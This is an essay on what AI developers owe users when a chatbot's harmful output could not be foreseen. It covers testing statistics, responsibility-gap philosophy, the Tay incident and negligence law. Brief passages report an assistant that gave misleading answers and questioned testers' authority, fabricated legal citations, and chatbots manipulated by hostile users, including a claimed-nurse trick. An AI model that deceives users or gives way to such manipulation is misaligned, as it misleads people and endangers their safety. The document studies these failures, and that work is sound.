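# What developers owe users when they cannot foresee what a generative AI system will say

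## Why developers cannot foresee what a generative system will say

A generative system is software, trained on data, that composes new text, images or speech in reply to a request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people ask practical questions about money, illness, the law and travel. In March 2025 Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, relied on ChatGPT's incorrect answer that he did not need a visa to attend a conference abroad. He got stuck at an airport and missed the conference, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry with a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents.

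Nobody at OpenAI wrote that answer, checked it or knew of it before Pollard did, but he acted on it. What does a company owe a user like him when it did not foresee the answer that caused the damage?

Losses like Pollard's are common. PBS News' *take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey, from the professional-services platform Pearl.com, relies on self-reports, so it is better evidence that such losses are common than of their exact rate.

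A developer is the organisation that trains a system, or decides how it behaves and when to release it. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or an airline, that offers or uses another organisation's system in its own service. The user is the person who makes the request and reads the answer. Pollard dealt with OpenAI directly, so his case had no separate deployer. If he had typed the same question into a chat window on an airline's website, the airline would have been the deployer. Knowledge of the risk would then have been split, because the airline would know that its passengers ask about visas, while the developer would know how the underlying model had performed in tests. An airline that retrains the model, or writes the instructions that govern its behaviour, is also doing part of the developer's work.

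### How a language model composes an answer

A text chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, the developer first gathers a vast amount of text. Clarke (2024), in *Responsible Application of Generative AI*, lists web pages, research publications, media collections and social media among the usual sources, and objects that developers take them in indiscriminately, mixing refereed articles with angry posts. Developers do filter the text, but nobody checks whether each statement in it is true.

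During training on this text, the program receives a passage with the next word hidden and gives every word in its vocabulary a weight according to how likely it is to come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the real word would have got more weight. After an immense number of repetitions, the program becomes very good at predicting the next word. In later rounds of refinement, people write or rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards the answers those people prefer. Clarke describes this stage as labour-intensive, experimental and liable to have unforeseen consequences.

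When a user sends a request, the software runs the text through the parameters to get a weighted list of possible next tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Suppose the question is whether an Australian needs a visa, and the answer so far reads "Australian citizens". In this invented example, the list gives "do" a weight of 55%, "need" 35%, "can" 8%, and thousands of other tokens the remaining 2%. The software picks a token at random in proportion to the weights, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the parameters again to get the next list. If it picks "do", "not need a visa" is likely to follow, and the rest of the paragraph will tend to agree with that opening.

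This loop does not look up the visa rules. Many chatbots can now search the web and add the results to the text they work from, which makes errors less likely, but the model still generates the answer one draw at a time.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

The random draw is the most obvious reason why a developer cannot know an answer in advance, and probably the least important. Even with only two plausible candidates for each word, a 200-word answer could take about 10⁶⁰ forms. The draw also hides rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to the same request and measured the share that showed some unwanted behaviour, which they call the request's elicitation probability. For many requests the share was above zero but below 1%. A tester who tried such a request ten times would have a more than 90% chance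 of seeing nothing wrong. A developer can remove most of the randomness by having the software always pick the top-weighted word. This makes the answer more or less repeatable, but somebody still has to send the request to find out what it is.

Developers cannot test a chatbot on every possible request, because it accepts anything a person can type. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's developers may not know most of what it can do, because an ability can go unnoticed until someone enters the right input. One of their examples is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 model for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

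One group of developers tested its language models on a task nobody had intended them for. The developers gave the models short descriptions of criminal defendants in a Florida county and asked which would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk score built for the purpose. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants; the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The model had acquired a contentious skill and a racial bias in using it, and its developers learned of both only because they tested for them.

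Developers of ordinary software can consult its code. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) point out that conventional code is fixed at release and that some group of people understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. They call neural networks, which include language models, notoriously opaque. A developer can print out every parameter of a network, but the result is a list of numbers. Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of these networks, but the practical way to find out what a model will answer is still to run it.

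Developers can forecast a model's average performance well. Ganguli and colleagues show that a model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, while particular abilities may appear suddenly. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where the seasonal average is easier to predict than any one day.

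Conversation makes a model's output harder to foresee because the software normally sends the model the preceding exchange, including its own earlier answers, along with the latest message. A chance word in the second reply can therefore change the twentieth. Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant to say something offensive, and it produced a list of offences by other AI systems, with some of the details made up. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority. A test that stopped at the first reply would have caught the made-up details but not the misleading answers that followed.

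Some chatbots keep notes on a user from past conversations and add them to the input of new ones, so something a user said weeks ago can affect a reply today. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model different text, and a developer who tests the question on its own has not tested the input the model receives from either person.

Developers also keep changing the system by retraining the model, rewriting the standing instructions that precede each conversation, or connecting new tools. Since the same parameters serve every subject, a change meant to make answers warmer can also alter answers about medicines. Test results for the old version are then only indirect evidence about the new one. Unlike with the other sources of surprise, developers choose when to make these changes and can test them first, which bears on what they owe users.

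The last source of unpredictability is learning after release, which is found mainly in an earlier generation of bots. Miller and colleagues call any software that changes its program in response to its interactions "learning software". Microsoft's Tay, which picked up habits of speech from Twitter users in 2016, was an example. Within a few hours, the public is using a different program from the one the developer tested.

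Today's chatbots do not normally work like that. Their parameters stay fixed between updates. When a chatbot recalls a user's allergy, it has not learned it in Miller's sense; the software has put a line about the allergy into the input. Developers may train a later version on people's conversations, but that version is also an update. The random draw, the unlimited requests, the opaque internals, the long conversations and the updates still make outputs hard to foresee. But the developer of a fixed model can test the same model that it will release, which the developer of learning software could not do.

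### Foreseeable in kind and foreseeable in particular

"Unforeseen" covers two quite different situations. An output is foreseeable in kind if a developer could expect its type, though not its wording, time or recipient. It is foreseeable in particular if a developer could have predicted that very output. (Courts use "foreseeable" for a legal test of their own.)

Pollard's specific answer was nearly impossible to predict, but an error of that kind was easy to foresee. People ask chatbots about visas, entry rules vary by passport and change often, and the model writes a confident answer whether or not it is correct. Ata reports a similar case five months later in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*, in which a couple could not board their trip to Puerto Rico after ChatGPT answered that they needed no visa. That answer was incomplete rather than false,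 which may be harder to catch.

Invented citations show the difference between foreseeing a kind of error and foreseeing a particular one. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 for filing a brief that cited nonexistent cases. One of them, Steven Schwartz, told the judge: "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases." Fortune's *Lawyer fired after ChatGPT use is sticking with AI tools* (2023) quotes the remark in a story about another lawyer who had trusted the tool too much. Two years later, lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell were penalized over fake cases in a defamation suit, NPR (2025) reported. No developer could have predicted the names of these cases. But citations follow a highly regular pattern, which a model trained to predict the next word will reproduce whether or not the case exists, and Ganguli and colleagues had published their example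 of made-up facts before ChatGPT came out. Developers could therefore foresee this kind of error all along, including when at least one professional user had no idea it was possible.

A wrong drug dose is also foreseeable in kind, because users ask about medicines and a slightly wrong dose reads as naturally in a sentence as the right one. But testing can also make some particular dose errors predictable. A developer could list the hundred medicines people ask about most, put plain questions about each to the model several hundred times, and count the wrong answers. If the model gives the wrong child's dose of a common painkiller in 2% of trials, the developer can predict that error for that drug, even if it cannot say which parent will receive it. The same error is much harder to predict when it occurs forty messages into a conversation about something else.

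Whether developers can foresee a kind of output, and how much foreseeing it helps them, depends largely on how narrowly the kind is described. Every developer can foresee "a false statement", but this helps very little because it doesn't show them what to fix. "A wrong children's dose of this painkiller" is harder to foresee, but a developer who does foresee it can act on it the same day. Someone who wants to blame a developer will be tempted to describe the kind broadly, while the developer will be tempted to describe it narrowly. The most useful description for judging precautions is probably the narrowest one that reasonable testing would have found.

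A harmful answer of a new type cannot be foreseen before it first appears, either in particular or, on any useful description, in kind. Writing about learning software, Miller and colleagues argue that developers who fail to anticipate a given behaviour should still have anticipated that some behaviour they had not thought of would occur. That is right as a general expectation, and it also applies to fixed models, because there is so much about them that developers cannot inspect or test. It gives a developer reason to watch the system closely after release and to be able to stop it, but it is too general for anyone to write a filter or a specific warning from it. The excuse ends once the first case comes to light, because the type is then known and the next case is foreseeable in kind.

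### The arithmetic of testing

Developers test their systems before release, and a long run of clean results is reassuring. How reassuring can be worked out. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation ends in some given kind of failure. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set that probability at 5% and solve for *p*:

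(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe it as very accurate for large *n* and explain that it is needed because the standard formula for such bounds breaks down when there are no failures. The usual margin of error depends on the observed failure rate, so with no failures it is zero, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations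 with no deaths or complications, for series of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, it gives a maximum risk of 10%, compared with an exact figure of about 9.5%.

If a chatbot passes 100,000 tests without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is 3/100,000, or 0.003%. At an illustrative volume of 40 million conversations a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 1,200 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the developer cannot tell from the tests. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 120 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of real traffic.

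Actual test sets are usually much smaller than 100,000. Jones and colleagues put the typical size at hundreds to thousands of requests, compared with the billions that deployed models process daily. A system that passes all 1,000 requests in a test could still fail 0.3% of the time, which would mean 120,000 failures in the same 40 million conversations.

Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the rule behind them requires independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, explains. Chatbot tests are often not independent. If a developer produces its 100,000 requests by filling names and numbers into 200 templates, and requests from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the run provides evidence closer to that of 200 independent tests. The bound is then about 1.5%.

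The rule's assumption of a constant probability holds even though some requests are riskier than others, provided testers draw requests at random from real use. Each draw then carries the same average chance of failure. The rule becomes unreliable when the tests come from elsewhere. Staff tend to write short, clear test questions and send them to a model with no memory of the person asking, while users ramble, misspell, switch languages, leave out important facts and carry on for hours.

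Suppose a failure occurs only in very long conversations, which make up 1% of real use but none of the test set. If 1% of those conversations go wrong, the system fails 4,000 times a day at the volume above, more than three times the supposed maximum. Ten million more short tests would not reveal the failure. A trial release to a limited group of real users brings testing closer to real use, though Jones and colleagues note that it cannot account for changes in use over time.

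Their own method gets more information from a small test. Instead of marking each request as a pass or fail, they record its elicitation probability. They then use the ten highest values in the test set to fit a line describing how the worst value grows with the number of requests, and extend that line to the scale of a real release. In experiments on attempts to misuse the models, forecasts for 90,000 requests based on only 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Developers can therefore roughly forecast the risk of a kind of failure, but an error of a factor of ten could mean that 1,000 people a day get a bad answer instead of 100.

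The forecasts are also reliable only if the test requests come from the same population as the real ones, so they would miss the long conversations in the example above too. Someone also has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure it. Any test has this limit, because it can find only the failures that the people or programs marking the answers would recognise. A developer can write the marking scheme in advance for an invented citation or a wrong dose, but an answer that causes a type of harm nobody has yet seen may already be in the test results, marked as a pass.

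## Whether developers are responsible for what they could not foresee

If no reasonable test would have caught a harmful answer, it seems unfair to blame the developer for it. But blame is only one part of responsibility, and a blameless developer may still owe the user something. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is still answerable to the parents, who can ask him what happened, and he cannot decently reply that it has nothing to do with him. He may have a duty to repair what he can, if only by apologising. He also had duties of care before he set out, such as checking his brakes, whether or not an accident followed.

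The same goes for developers. If OpenAI had tested ChatGPT's visa answers as carefully as anyone could expect, Pollard would have had little reason to blame the company, but he could still have asked for an explanation, a refund and a fix. Legal liability is a separate matter, since a court can order people to pay even when nobody blames them.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has four premises:

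1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot know or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. Nobody else has that knowledge and control either.
4. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm these machines do, and that harm will continue. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

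With ordinary products, he explains, the instructions pass control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. A learning machine upsets this arrangement because nobody can fully list what it is supposed to do. One of his examples is an elevator system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator has changed its own settings since installation, and that nobody could have predicted this wait.

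A chatbot with fixed parameters does not change itself like this, but a weaker form of Matthias's argument applies to it. He argues that developers also lose control over ordinary neural networks, because they can find out what a network has learned only by testing it.

### Whether the premises hold

The first premise leaves out an important part of the usual view. On that view, as Goetze (2022) describes it in *Mind the Gap*, a person who caused a harm and had control over it is responsible if they knew it could happen or *should* have known. Philosophers disagree about when someone should have known. Michael Zimmerman thinks ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks people can be responsible without ever having been aware of doing wrong, if their ignorance comes from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions.

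Suppose a developer never tests its chatbot in long conversations. If its managers knew they should but skipped the tests to meet a launch date, both Zimmerman and Sher would blame them. If the idea never occurred to anyone, Zimmerman would excuse them, while Sher might still blame them, tracing the oversight to how little they cared about such risks. Sher's view seems to fit a company better, because a company can hire people to look for risks that others have missed.

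Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, object that Matthias's premise would excuse almost everybody. Psychologists have found that hunger, fatigue and hidden bias affect people's choices without their noticing, and that people often make up reasons for what they did. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that some of these findings are hotly contested. But the objection doesn't depend on them, because people routinely hold each other responsible for things done without full knowledge or control. Matthias therefore cannot require full knowledge, though this leaves open how much is enough.

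The second premise is true of particular answers but mostly false of kinds of answer. Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he grants that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically but dismisses the point because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people routinely judge risky work by its statistics. A hospital that knows one in fifty patients on a ward catches an infection cannot predict which patient will be next, but it is still to blame if it does nothing to prevent infections there.

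In another footnote, Matthias allows that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers, but calls this "a different point". For a chatbot's user it is almost the whole issue, because the developer did not choose the answer but did choose to release the system, to whom, and with what warnings. Vallor and Vierkant report that other philosophers have made a similar reply to Matthias, arguing that somebody could have declined to use a machine that was predictably unpredictable. His defenders answer that refusing would sacrifice the machine's benefits, an argument that relies on the fourth premise. But developers have more choices than releasing a system or scrapping it. A company can release a chatbot that helps with letters and recipes but declines questions about children's doses until the company has tested its answers to them. Society's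 need for chatbots in general does not excuse carelessness in making such choices.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which analyzes the fake cases in lawyers' filings, challenges the second premise more strongly. It argues that if a model's architecture and input can produce fabrications in a calculable way, they are a foreseeable engineering risk and no longer an accident. This argument first removes an excuse for lawyers, who now know what the tool does, but it also applies to the developer, who knew earlier.

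The remaining premise is that nobody else is responsible, and the machine is a poor candidate. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that people can judge a language model's outputs as good or bad, but that it is not appropriate to hold the model morally responsible for them. Goetze compares blaming a computer to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. Developers do train models with penalties, but Goetze considers this closer to retraining a badly raised dog than to blaming anyone.

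Deployers are better candidates for responsibility. According to *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026), an institution that uses a model's outputs in important work without checking them shares the responsibility, and sharing it does not reduce it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) takes the opposite view of chatbots that people use as counsellors. It argues that nobody can say why the model picked a particular token, and that none of the engineers, designers, service providers, regulators and users controls a particular output, so each can blame the complexity of the system. This probably describes accurately what companies will say after a failure, but it shows only that each party can blame someone else, and several of them could still be at fault.

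Outsiders have trouble finding out who was at fault when a system causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Developers could make fault easier to establish by keeping records and opening them to outsiders.

Matthias's argument holds only for the rare failures of careful developers, which leave a gap in blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) split the responsibility gap into four, which *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A harm can leave a gap in culpability without leaving any of the other three.

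### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic tweets, and Microsoft shut it down. The company said that some users had coordinated to make Tay respond inappropriately. Peter Lee, writing for Microsoft, said that its staff had built in a lot of filtering, studied how diverse groups of users got on with Tay and stress-tested it under various conditions. But they had missed this attack, and he accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

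Miller and colleagues fault Microsoft for more than missing one attack. They argue that the company knew Tay was designed to learn, so it should have expected surprises and taken precautions before the release. They adapt the maxim about ignorance of the law to conclude that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", and they call the release reckless.

Miller and colleagues also point out that if staff had read Tay's tweets before they went out, at least for the first 24 hours, the public would have seen none of the offensive ones. The attackers would have lost their audience and would not have known whether they had succeeded. Miller and colleagues contrast Tay with Candid, a social network whose software learned from people's posts to score them as positive or negative. Candid's software published nothing of its own, so a mistake affected one person's post and the developers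 could correct it on appeal.

They set out four imperatives for developers whose software learns from the public:

1. Control the environment in which the software first learns, so that it reinforces good behaviour and isolates bad. Microsoft could have used volunteers and regulated what they said to Tay.
2. Put better law and regulation in place, including something like the review boards that vet university research on people.
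3. Be exceptionally open and humble about what can be known about the system, above all about what the developers do not know.
4. Add safeguards beyond those for ordinary software: more testing, more safety features, more filtering and a longer wait before the public meets the system.

The second is really a job for lawmakers, though developers can set up review boards without waiting for them.

Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, was kinder to Microsoft because it had admitted its mistake. When a colleague said that nobody blames Photoshop for the pictures people make with it, she replied that Photoshop is a tool, whereas Tay was a bot that Microsoft itself had made. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, people might have condemned those customers, but they would still have talked about regulating the kit.

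Today's developers both run their own chatbots and sell others the means to build them. OpenAI is in the position Microsoft was in with Tay when it runs ChatGPT under its own name. When it sells an airline access to a model to build a chatbot, it is closer to selling a kit, and the airline becomes the chatbot's author.

### Whether the argument reaches chatbots that do not learn

The argument by Miller and colleagues applies only partly to today's chatbots. The part about developers not understanding what they have built applies in full, but the part about software changing after it is tested does not apply to a model with fixed parameters. Miller and colleagues seem to accept that their worry extends beyond software that learns, because one of their examples is a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which they say was not learning software.

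Of the four imperatives, the first changes most. Users cannot retrain a fixed chatbot by talking to it, so the developer has to control the training data and any user conversations that go into the next version. The other three apply unchanged. The fourth is even easier to meet with a fixed model, so a developer that skips the tests has less excuse than Microsoft had.

The argument about ignorance may still make developers responsible for too much. Any complicated product will sometimes surprise its makers. If they should always have expected a surprise, they are at fault for every one, however careful they were, so avoiding fault gives them no reason to be careful. Microsoft filtered and tested Tay, but under the maxim it would be just as much at fault if it had tested for ten years.

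Whether a developer is to blame depends on what it should have done differently. A developer that skips general precautions, such as a limited release or close monitoring, is to blame for unforeseen harm that those precautions would have prevented. A developer that took them all and still caused harm is answerable for it, but the maxim gives no reason to blame it. Microsoft is still to blame by this standard, because it could feasibly have read the tweets before they were posted, and because it had prepared for other kinds of abuse and so knew that people would try.

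*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a formal study of when software can exactly enforce a policy on a model's outputs, reaches a similar conclusion. Because no one can guarantee perfect enforcement in general, it is wrong to promise it. It is also wrong to cite that impossibility as a reason to disclaim responsibility for the results.

### Owing something without being at fault

Goetze accepts that often nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its developers still owe something. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but they should apologise, see whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, the other guests would think they had not understood what being a parent involves. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility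 and explains it by "moral entanglement", which occurs when it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins.

Developers choose a system's training data, set its training goals and decide when training is finished, so their intentions shape its behaviour even when they did not intend a particular result. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. When a system does damage, they should therefore apologise, offer compensation where possible, explain what happened, and change both the system and the way they build such systems. They do not have to wait until somebody proves fault, which helps a user who cannot see the developer's records.

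Goetze's account is weaker on how much each person owes. It makes the strength of the duty depend on how important the connection is to a person's identity, so parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. An engineer who sees the work as just a job would then owe less than a devoted colleague who did the same work, but that difference doesn't matter to a user harmed by the system. It makes more sense to place the duty on the company, which has the money, the records and the power to change the system.

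Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who made the Tay argument, replied to Goetze in *When AI Moves Downstream* (2023). They accept that vicarious responsibility sometimes applies, for instance when someone works on open-source machine-learning software and a stranger puts it to a harmful use, but they refuse to apply it to every system that learns. They argue that developers have a duty to anticipate problems and reduce risks before release, and are directly responsible if they neglect it. They cite a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bug that had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Altman wrote that the company felt "awful" and traced the bug to an open-source library. In the view of Grodzinsky and colleagues, he felt bad without accepting responsibility. Goetze's theory would be of little use if it gave companies a respectable way to do the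 same.

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) gives a more precise rule. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. They need not have done anything wrong. The lorry driver meets both conditions, because every driver has a duty to guard against hitting people. Since he failed to avoid the accident, he should do the next best thing and acknowledge his part in it, explain himself and show that he takes the loss seriously, because walking away would further insult the family.

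One of Kiener's examples is Amazon's Alexa, which told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Protecting children from dangerous suggestions is plainly part of building a voice assistant, so Alexa's developers are answerable for this one whether or not they could have predicted it. This reasoning works for foreseeable kinds of harm. It is less clear whether it applies to an entirely new kind of harm, since a duty to guard against that would have to be very general.

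Kiener concludes that AI produces too much responsibility rather than a gap in it. Engineers, testers, designers, regulators and users may all be fully answerable for one accident, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. In practice, though, nobody can question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. For a consumer chatbot, a fairly simple remedy is for the company to answer for everyone who worked on it. Kiener allows for something like this when he says that people who volunteer to take responsibility permit others to hold them to it without unfairness. But an explanation and an apology are easy for a company to give, and a user who has lost money may want more than that.

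### When other people build on the software

When other programmers build on a developer's software, Grodzinsky and colleagues use their Software Responsibility Attribution System to decide how far the original developer's responsibility extends. Under its Fixed History Model, the original developer has little responsibility for later uses. For example, the maker of a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, is not responsible for every program compiled with it. Under the Chained History Model, the original developer does bear responsibility for later uses, as with software that matches DNA samples. Five features of the software help decide which model applies.

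| Feature | Model it favours for AI | How the reasoning applies to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Neither | Language models do not manage a computer's hardware. |
| Risk | Chained | The authors' reason is that AI changes as it acquires information. That is not true of a model with fixed parameters, but its unpredictable answers are a risk too. |
| Sensitivity of the data | Chained | The developer chooses and cleans the training data, and data that is harmless item by item can do harm in bulk, for example by leaving out how some groups speak. |
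| Control over, or knowledge of, future users | Chained | Almost anyone may end up using the model. |
| General or special purpose | Fixed | The same model writes poems and answers questions about medicines. |

Grodzinsky and colleagues favor the chained model for language models, mainly because of the data. Matthias treats a lack of control as an excuse, but Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that open-source developers become more responsible by giving up control over who uses their code, while a company becomes less responsible by using prices and contracts to limit harmful uses. This view seems right when the developer chose to give up control. It also gives companies a reason to use the controls they have, such as closing the accounts of people who misuse a model.

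The system doesn't weight the features, so a count of three to one isn't decisive by itself. It also assumes that the software is well made and is meant for situations with no clear ethical failure, so a developer who skipped the tests cannot use it as an excuse. And a developer that sells a version of its model for doctors can no longer argue that the model is general-purpose.

### Whether there is a gap at all

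Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks the debate over responsibility gaps rests on a confusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility for a harm to a person, they can hold that person responsible, so there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fit subject of responsibility either, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is still no gap. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, take the more moderate view that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

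The second half of Tigard's dilemma is hard to accept. It may be a mistake to look for a culprit after a careful developer's system goes wrong, but the injured user still needs help, and calling the demand for one confused does not provide it. But Tigard also points out, as Vallor and Vierkant report, that people already hold owners to account for dogs that bite, and that they can demand that a system do better in future.

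Vallor and Vierkant agree that responsibility is a flexible set of social practices, and they add that holding people responsible is justified if, over time, it makes them act more responsibly. This works among people partly because they are vulnerable to each other. Someone who lets a friend down has to face the friend's anger. A chatbot's user is vulnerable to the system, but the system feels nothing, and the people behind it will probably never hear from the user. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap. It is a reason to care whether a person reads users' complaints and whether the engineers see them.

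Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that a person deserves credit for a good result only if they showed effort or talent or made some sacrifice, but can deserve blame for a bad one just by being careless. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay gets no credit if it is good and can be blamed if it is false. Companies may be inclined to reverse these standards by claiming credit for a chatbot's good answers and blaming the technology for the bad ones.

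This argument is mostly about users. Developers put a great deal of skill into their systems, so they can deserve credit for a system's overall accuracy, but hardly for one lucky answer. They also deserve blame for carelessness in how they built and released the system as a whole. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that developers stress how inaccurate outputs can be, attach disclaimers to text that may mislead, and improve their moderation. In 2023 they also thought nobody should yet use these outputs for important decisions.

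### Three cases

Suppose a chatbot's answer leads a parent to give a child too much of a common painkiller, and the child spends a night in hospital. In the first case, the developer had tested thousands of dosing questions, including in long conversations, and was monitoring the system closely when it failed for the first time. In the second, the developer had tested nothing, and the chatbot got a plain question wrong. In the third, a hostile user tricked the chatbot into writing a false dosing chart and posted it online, where the parent found it. The table applies the philosophers' stated rules to these cases, which the philosophers themselves did not discuss.

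| Position | Well-tested system | Untested system | Hostile user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. | Ignorance is a weak excuse, since tests would have shown the risk. | The hostile user had control and is to blame. |
| Miller and colleagues | The developer is responsible, because it should have expected surprises. | The developer was reckless. | The developer shares responsibility, as with Tay. |
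| Goetze | No blame, but the developer should apologise, explain and make amends. | The same duties, plus blame if it should have known. | The same duties to the parent, whoever is to blame. |
| Grodzinsky and colleagues | Perhaps only vicarious responsibility. | Direct responsibility. | Direct if the developer neglected safeguards, otherwise vicarious. |
| Kiener | The developer must answer to the parent. | It must answer, and the answer will expose its fault. | Both the developer and the hostile user must answer. |
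| Tigard | Nobody need be at fault, but people can demand improvement. | Responsibility traces to the developer. | Responsibility traces first to the hostile user. |
| Porsdam Mann and colleagues | No blame without carelessness. | Blame for carelessness. | Blame for the hostile user, and for a careless developer. |

There is no good defence for releasing a system without testing it. Even on Matthias's view, the developer of a fixed model could have found the error by asking the model the question.

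Under most of the positions, the careful developer is also not to blame, and the main disagreement is about who should pay for the night in hospital. Matthias would spread the cost across society through taxes or insurance, while Goetze would have the developers offer compensation. There is a good moral argument for Goetze's answer. The developer knew that some failures would get past its tests, chose to release the system anyway, and earns money from the conversations that go well. It can also spread the cost of the rare bad ones over millions of users, while the parent would have to bear it alone. However, the parent could have read the packet, and a developer that must pay for every such error may stop its system from answering medical questions, even though the answers help many other people. These objections affect how much the developer should pay, but they don't justify refusing an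 explanation or a fix.

When a hostile user tricks the system, the developer's responsibility depends much on how hard the trick was. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses crimes involving AI agents, considers the defence that another person's intervention broke the chain between the developer and the harm. It would let developers use this defence only against sophisticated attempts to get round their safeguards, because otherwise they could build weak ones and blame anyone who got past them. The developer shares the blame if the chatbot wrote the false chart as soon as someone claimed to be a nurse, but probably not if an expert needed a week of work to get it. Once the trick is online, though, anyone can use it in a minute, so a failure that was excusable at first may be the developer's fault a month later.

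## What the law asks of developers when an output was unforeseen

The developer may owe an apology to the parent in the painkiller case, but the parent will probably need a legal claim to make the developer pay the hospital bill. The parent could bring several kinds of claim, and foreseeability has a different role in each.

### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the person suing has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury as a result. Foreseeability matters at each step. The developer normally owes a duty only to people it could foresee putting at risk, and has to guard only against risks it could foresee. Even a careless developer may avoid paying if the injury was too remote from the risk that made its conduct careless.

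To decide what counts as reasonable care, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Skipping a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that testing a chatbot's dosing answers would cost $2 million a year and prevent 100 injuries costing an average of $50,000 each. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that skips the tests is careless. If the tests would prevent only 20 such injuries, the expected loss is $1 million and the developer may skip them. A kind of injury that nobody could have expected adds nothing to the right-hand side, however bad it turns out to be.

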